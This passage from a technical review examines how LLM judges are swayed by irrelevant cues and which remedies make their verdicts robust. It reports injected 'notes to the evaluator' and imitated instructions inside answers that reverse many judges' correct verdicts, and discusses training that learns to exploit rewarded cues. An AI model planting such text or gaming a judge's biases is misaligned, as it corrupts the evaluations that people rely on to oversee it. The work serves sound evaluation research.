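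A cue that the judge penalises becomes rarer in the same way. For example, if current judges penalise real citations as they do invented ones, a filter based on their verdicts would remove well-sourced answers from the training data.

Park and colleagues provide some evidence about what a judge accepts, because they compared acceptance by an LLM with hidden conditions that involve no LLM. After each simulation attempt, a program measured physical errors and an LLM critic reviewed the result. Together they either accepted the result or returned it for revision, up to three times. This process assessed results one at a time rather than in pairs, but it selected them much as a data filter would.

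Between 81 and 91% of the accepted results met the hidden conditions. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the evaluator accepted 57 of 80 results, but 11 of those had not solved the task, so about a fifth of a training set built from the accepted results would have been wrong. The evaluator made the opposite error more often for GPT-6 Astra, where it rejected 34 results, 17 of which had solved the task. Not all of these 17 rejections were mistakes, because the evaluator also considered visual quality and the hidden conditions did not.

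Revision helped Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solve ten more tasks each, but each model also lost five tasks that its first attempt had solved, because the system kept a later, worse version that the evaluator judged better.

The answers a judge accepts are less reliable when good answers are rare. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. If half of the answers are good, 90% of those it accepts are good. If only one in ten is good, the judge accepts 9 good and 9 bad answers out of every 100, so half of the accepted answers are bad. This matters when a developer keeps generating answers to a hard question until the judge accepts one.

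In a further test, Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 retry 40 tasks that it had failed. Only 3 of its 7 accepted results had solved the task when it started afresh each time, compared with 9 of 12 when it received the critic's feedback. The numbers are too small to establish that feedback makes acceptance more reliable, but 3 out of 7 is far below the 90% for Opus on the full set of tasks.

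### Training on verdicts and probabilities

A model can also train directly on verdicts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, uses pairs of answers with one marked as preferred, and trains the model to make that answer more likely relative to the other. DPO builds on the Bradley–Terry model, so flips have similar effects in training and in a ranking. Random flips make the preferences look weaker than they are, but more data can compensate for that. One-sided flips train the model to treat the cue as part of what makes an answer good, and more data of the same kind strengthens that effect.

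Some training methods use a score as the reward instead of a verdict, and a typed decision model's probability is an obvious choice for that score. A judge can then pass a robustness test and still give a misleading reward. Suppose it prefers an answer with probability 0.70, and an irrelevant cue raises this to 0.82. The verdict stays the same, so the change doesn't affect the robustness rate. But the reward rises by 0.12, so training to maximise the reward will favour the cue.

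For four of the cues that Lukassen and colleagues tested, shifts of this size without a flip were about as common as flips. An evaluator who counts only flips would therefore miss about half the prompts on which these cues had a substantial effect. Lukassen and colleagues point out the danger for training but did not train a model on the probabilities, so it is unclear how much of the shift a model would learn to exploit.

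A well-calibrated judge can still be biased, because its probabilities can match its accuracy on average even if a cue raises some of them and lowers others. Across the eight decision models, better calibration did not go with less bias. On the pairs from preference datasets, Solar Decide had the worst calibration of the eight, with an average confidence of 90% but an accuracy of only 67%. It also had the lowest average bias. Despite this low bias, it would be a noisy source of rewards, because its probabilities moved by about 0.10 when it received the same prompt again, compared with 0.003 for the median model.

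A developer who checks the trained model with the same judge won't discover the problem. If training has made a rewarded cue more common, the new model will beat the old one more often in that judge's verdicts, whether or not its answers have improved. To tell whether they have, the developer needs a measure that doesn't share the judge's bias, such as human labels or questions with answers that a program can check.

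## Which remedies make verdicts more robust

Some remedies make a judge more accurate without making it harder to sway, and most published tests measure only accuracy. To show that a remedy improves robustness, a test has to compare the judge's verdicts with and without a cue that might sway it.

### Telling the judge what to ignore

The easiest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. All eight typed decision models still showed position bias, and three still favoured the answer with a famous model's name. The LLM judges of 2026 received the same instruction and hardly reacted to the order. These results don't show the instruction's effect, because no judge ran without it. Subramanian's tests always included a rule to ignore claims about grading inside an answer, so they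 don't show that rule's effect either. Even with the rule, a note to the evaluator often misled nine of the 14 typed decision models.

Rewording or rearranging the request doesn't reliably help. Subramanian asked Kev-4B the same question in three wordings and both orders. Compared with using one wording in both orders, this changed accuracy by between −1.9 and +1.6 points on four benchmarks. Lukassen and colleagues found that asking a separate question about each criterion cut Clef's mean excess from 11.8 to 7.7 changed verdicts per 100, but raised Tev1's from 11.7 to 15.1. Changing the layout alone changed about 5% of the verdicts, so a team that switches layouts has to test its judge again.

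It is safer to remove a cue before the judge reads the answers, because a cue that never reaches the judge can't affect its verdict. An evaluator can withhold model names or strip out markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold text, with almost no effort. *Judging the Judges* recommends normalising the format of answers but doesn't measure the effect. Padding and tone are harder to remove, because an LLM that rewrites an answer may also change its content.

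### Judging in both orders

Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders removes position bias, because each answer appears once in each position. For the typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, averaging doubled the number of judge runs and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

Averaging the two orders does not remove the effect of cues other than position. Suppose a citation lowers an answer's probability from 0.70 to 0.50 in one order and from 0.50 to 0.30 in the other. The average falls from 0.60 to 0.40, so the verdict still flips. In Subramanian's tests, Mercury-Decide lost 49% of its correct verdicts to the note even though every verdict combined both orders.

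Recording a tie when the two verdicts differ can also lower accuracy. *Judging the Judges*, published in April 2026, compares eight strategies against a plain prompt, using five judges, 400 pairs from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar. The experiments ran between April and June 2025, so all five judges are now old. The table shows how much three of the strategies changed agreement with the human labels, in percentage points. "Both orders" uses the tie rule, and "step by step" asks for an analysis before the verdict. "Combined" asks the judge to reason and to score five criteria, in both orders and with the tie rule.

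| Judge | MT-Bench: both orders | MT-Bench: step by step | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: both orders | LLMBar: step by step | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −7.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 | +7.2 | +11.5 | −4.0 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −11.1 | +3.0 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +3.0 | +1.0 | +4.5 | −6.5 | +4.0 | −13.0 |
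| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 | +2.0 | +7.5 | −1.5 | +3.0 | +1.0 |

Judging each pair in both orders raised agreement with the labels for every judge on MT-Bench and lowered it for every judge on LLMBar. Much of this difference comes from how the two datasets label ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while four of the five judges called only 3 to 4% ties under the plain prompt, so a rule that produces more ties can bring those judges closer to the labels. On LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie is an error. Averaging avoids this problem because it produces a tie only when the result is exactly one half.

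### Reasoning before the verdict

The combined strategy gave the largest gain on MT-Bench, raising Claude Sonnet 4 from 58.0% to 69.5%. With the same strategy, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0%, the highest figure in the study, at about a fifteenth of Claude's cost.

But the combined strategy did not make the judges more robust to padding. The same study includes 50 pairs in which one answer is a longer version of the other with no new facts. The score is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer version minus the share where it chose the shorter one, so a judge without a length bias scores zero. With the combined strategy, the score rose from −0.04 to +0.28 for GPT-4o, from −0.12 to +0.14 for Claude, from +0.44 to +0.56 for Llama and from +0.24 to +0.36 for Gemini Flash. Only Gemini Pro's score fell, from +0.40 to +0.32. With so few pairs, the smaller changes could be due to chance,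 but the results are not evidence that the gain in agreement came from resisting padding.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for markdown, but most of it remained. On pairs with the same content in markdown and in plain prose, an equivalent score fell from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro. The combined strategy raised Claude's score to 0.73. Part of this preference could be reasonable if markdown is easier to read. However, on 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose markdown only 57% of the time, while Claude chose it 83% of the time and Gemini Pro 97%.

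In current models with built-in reasoning, reasoning mainly makes verdicts more robust to the order of the answers. In Subramanian's tests, it made GPT-5.6's verdicts much more consistent when the answers were swapped, but helped only a little against emotional tone and invented citations. It also raised the cost from $3.29 to $6.76 per 1,000 judgments.

### Reference answers

Given a reference solution, the judge can check each answer against it instead of deciding which is better overall. In Subramanian's tests, the judge only had to say whether each answer's final result agreed with a solution that GPT-5.6 had written. This brought accuracy on JudgeBench above 90% for 11 of the 14 typed decision models and raised Kev-4B's from 66.6% to 88.0%.

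Some evidence also suggests that references make verdicts more robust. On RM-Bench, Kev-4B was 26.0 points less accurate when the worse answer was more elaborate than when the better answer was. With a reference, it was 1.9 points more accurate when the worse answer was more elaborate. Jev's gap shrank from 12.9 points to 0.1. Subramanian reports this test for only these two models, and did not combine references with notes to the judge, citations or emotional tone.

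References can't help a judge choose between two answers that both reach the right result. In the pairs that CALM rewrites in an emotional tone, for example, both answers are meant to be correct, so both would match the reference. A reference can also mislead a judge when a task has no single correct answer. On the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, Kev-4B picked the right response out of four 50% of the time with a checklist but only 28% with a reference, barely better than guessing.

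The cost of using a reference depends on how many answers share it. With one pair per prompt, Kev-4B with a reference cost $4.47 per 1,000 JudgeBench judgments, compared with $0.18 for asking it in both orders. Writing the references accounted for nearly all of the difference. In another test, each judge had to pick a correct response from sixteen. Jev with one reference per prompt succeeded 90.8% of the time at $0.0051 per prompt. GPT-5.6 with reasoning, which scored the responses itself, succeeded 91.2% of the time at $0.0827 per prompt.

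### Checklists for each answer

A checklist replaces the comparison with yes/no questions about one answer at a time. Subramanian used six general questions, such as whether the final answer is correct, and three to six more that Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote for each prompt. The answer with the higher average score wins. The judge never sees the two answers together, so their order can't matter. Writing the prompt-specific questions cost $0.16 per 1,000 prompts, on top of the cost of the decision model's calls.

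Checklists raised the accuracy of weaker models, four of which gained 8.1 to 17.2 points on LLMBar. Among the five strongest models, the only significant gain was 6.9 points for pplx-decider on RM-Bench.

Their effect on robustness is larger but uneven. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts that two kinds of added text reversed, for eight of the 14 models.

| Judge | Note to the evaluator: direct comparison | Note to the evaluator: checklist | Imitated instruction: direct comparison | Imitated instruction: checklist |
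|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury-Decide | 49.0 | 19.8 | 1.2 | 7.7 |
| Clef-flash | 40.4 | 16.7 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Kev-4B | 32.2 | 24.2 | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| DReX v2.0 | 27.8 | 22.2 | 4.1 | 17.5 |
| Jev 1.14 | 23.3 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Span-02 | 20.2 | 23.0 | 7.7 | 19.7 |
| d1 | 4.2 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| DReX-Max | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 21.7 |

Checklists helped eight of the nine models that were vulnerable to the note, all except Span-02. But checklists made several models more vulnerable to the imitated instruction. DReX-Max, one of the most robust judges in direct comparisons, lost more than a fifth of its correct verdicts.

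A judge using a checklist can also look robust because it detects fewer differences between answers. When the better answer had an angry, fearful or sad tone, Kev-4B kept 55 to 69% of its verdicts with a checklist and 7 to 40% in a direct comparison. But the checklist also lowered its detection of broken reasoning from 97% to 69% and its accuracy on the unaltered CALM pairs from 89.3% to 68.8%. A test that includes only irrelevant cues would have counted the first change as an improvement and would not have measured either decline.

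### Escalating uncertain verdicts

In an escalation scheme, a cheap judge decides every pair and passes the ones it is uncertain about to a stronger judge. Subramanian used three typed decision models as the first judge and Claude Opus 5.5 as the second. For each benchmark, Subramanian used 30% of the prompts to find the lowest confidence threshold that kept accuracy within one point of Opus's, then tested the scheme on the other 70%.

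| Benchmark | First judge | First judge alone | Share escalated | With escalation | Opus alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | pplx-decider 1.2 | 90.0 | 17 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| LLMBar | Jev 1.14 | 87.5 | 10 | 90.7 | 91.7 |
| LLMBar | Kev-4B | 78.2 | 80 | 91.0 | 91.7 |
| JudgeBench | pplx-decider 1.2 | 81.5 | 41 | 91.5 | 94.4 |
| JudgeBench | Jev 1.14 | 81.5 | 60 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| JudgeBench | Kev-4B | 65.3 | 67 | 89.5 | 94.4 |
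| RewardBench 2 | pplx-decider 1.2 | 81.1 | 6 | 84.7 | 90.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | Jev 1.14 | 82.0 | 0 | 82.0 | 90.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | Kev-4B | 68.5 | 16 | 73.4 | 90.5 |

On LLMBar, pplx-decider with escalation matched Opus at 21% of the cost, but even without escalation it trailed Opus by only 1.7 points, or about five of the roughly 290 test items. On JudgeBench, escalation raised accuracy by 10 to 24 points, but Opus had to judge 41 to 67% of the items, and accuracy stayed 2 to 5 points below that of Opus alone. On RewardBench 2, the escalation threshold failed. The sample used to set it for Kev-4B happened to be easier than the test items, and Jev escalated nothing. Subramanian concludes that a team needs a few hundred labelled items from its own task to set the threshold.

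These figures all measure accuracy on unaltered answers. Escalation should also catch many flips, because most cues mainly change close calls, and a verdict flipped by a weak cue is still a close call. Lukassen and colleagues warn that confidence does not protect against an emotional tone or a citation on the better answer, because these flip even confident verdicts.

A confidence threshold catches a verdict changed by a cue only if the judge's confidence ends up below the threshold, because the evaluator sees only the probability the judge gives after reading the cue. If a sad tone lowers the judge's probability for the better answer from 0.95 to 0.39, the judge prefers the other answer with a confidence of 0.61, and a strict threshold would still escalate the pair. If the tone lowers it to 0.10, the wrong verdict has a confidence of 0.90 and is accepted.

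The second judge must also resist the cue. Opus kept only 9% of its verdicts when the better answer was written in an angry tone, so escalating those pairs to Opus would rarely restore the original verdict. Even without a cue, judges often make the same mistakes that another judge makes confidently. Lukassen and colleagues cite a study of grading with rubrics in which about 96% of LLM verdicts matched Jev's wrong answer on its most confident errors.

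### Panels of judges

A panel takes the majority verdict of several judges. Suppose that three judges agree on a set of pairs, and a cue flips each judge's verdict on 10% of them. If the flips are independent, the majority changes only when at least two judges flip, which happens with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The panel therefore cuts the flip rate from 10% to 2.8%, but it uses three judges instead of one. If all three flip on the same pairs, the majority also flips on 10% of pairs, so the extra calls don't lower the rate.

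Real judges fall between these cases. Suppose that each judge flips 35% of the time on the same fifth of the pairs and 3.75% of the time on the rest, which again averages 10%. When one judge flips, another flips on the same pair about 26% of the time, close to the 27% that Lukassen and colleagues measured between typed decision models and LLM judges. The panel's majority verdict flips on about 6% of pairs, so the panel removes less than half of a single judge's flips.

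A panel is less robust than a single judge when a cue sways most of its members. The median LLM judge of 2026 changed 80% of its verdicts when the better answer had an angry tone. If three such judges changed their verdicts independently, the majority verdict would change about 90% of the time.

Panels seem better suited to order effects, where judges can favor opposite positions. In the finance benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, swapping the order of the two questions changed a smaller share of the consensus verdicts than of any single judge's.

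Google recommends using several judges as part of a three-part auditing method (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*). First, a team should run the judge several times on the same output and measure how much its scores vary. Second, the team should compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. If 95 of 100 outputs are acceptable, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time but catches no faults, and a chance-corrected measure scores it zero. Third, the team should have separate evaluators score separate criteria, and run at least two different models on each output.

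The first step measures repeatability, but Kev-4B's results showed that a judge can be perfectly repeatable without being robust. The third step can reveal biases that differ between models. Google suggests that consensus between models can help teams spot a decline in evaluation quality without immediate human review, but two models that react to a cue in the same way will agree, which hides the bias they share. None of the three steps in Lagonsin's account adds a cue to see whether the verdict changes, so a team that follows them would still need a perturbation test.

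### Correcting the judge's probabilities afterwards

Researchers can also use human labels to correct individual verdicts after the judge has given them. *A CALLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents one such method, CaLLM, which treats a bias as a systematic error within a group of comparisons. For example, a judge may give the longer answer an average probability of 0.80 when people prefer it only 60% of the time.

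Let *f*(*X*) be the judge's probability that the first answer in comparison *X* is better, and let *Y* be 1 if people prefer that answer and 0 if they don't. CaLLM adjusts *f* until, as nearly as possible,

average of *Y* − *f*(*X*) = 0

within every group and every band of confidence. This is called multicalibration, because ordinary calibration requires the errors to cancel only over all comparisons together. Nobody has to list the groups in advance. The program receives the judge's original probability and a numerical representation of how the two answers differ in content, then searches for groups where the judge is consistently too high or too low.

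The correction changes a verdict only if it moves the probability across 0.5. If the new probabilities are well calibrated, these changes improve accuracy on average. Suppose 10% of verdicts change, and the corrected judge gives each new choice a probability of 0.60. The new choices are right 60% of the time and the old ones 40%, so overall accuracy rises by 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 percentage points.

The paper tests CaLLM on five datasets of 709 to 73,900 comparisons, with the open-weight model Muse-Glimmer-30B as judge. The test uses only comparisons that the correction has not learned from. Compared with the raw judge, the median reduction in calibration error was about 64% for groups based on position, 60% for length and 46% for the model family that wrote the answers. The best reductions from other methods were 36%, 22% and 31%. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average, and from 63% to 69% on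 the largest dataset. When the program also received labels for the three kinds of group, the error for length fell by about another third.

CaLLM needs no extra calls to the judge, but it needs human preference labels, and it improved most on the datasets with the most labels. In all 14 combinations of dataset and bias in the paper, it also had a lower error than simpler calibration methods that learn from the same kind of labels.

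These results show better accuracy and smaller average errors within groups. The paper states that its definition of bias differs from checking whether a verdict stays the same after a swap, and it doesn't test whether adding a cue changes the verdict. A judge could be right on average about long answers and still change its verdict when someone pads one of them. The correction can also miss a cue that was absent from the labelled comparisons, such as a new kind of note to the evaluator. And if the people who supplied the labels preferred confident or well-formatted answers regardless of content, CaLLM would make the judge prefer them too.
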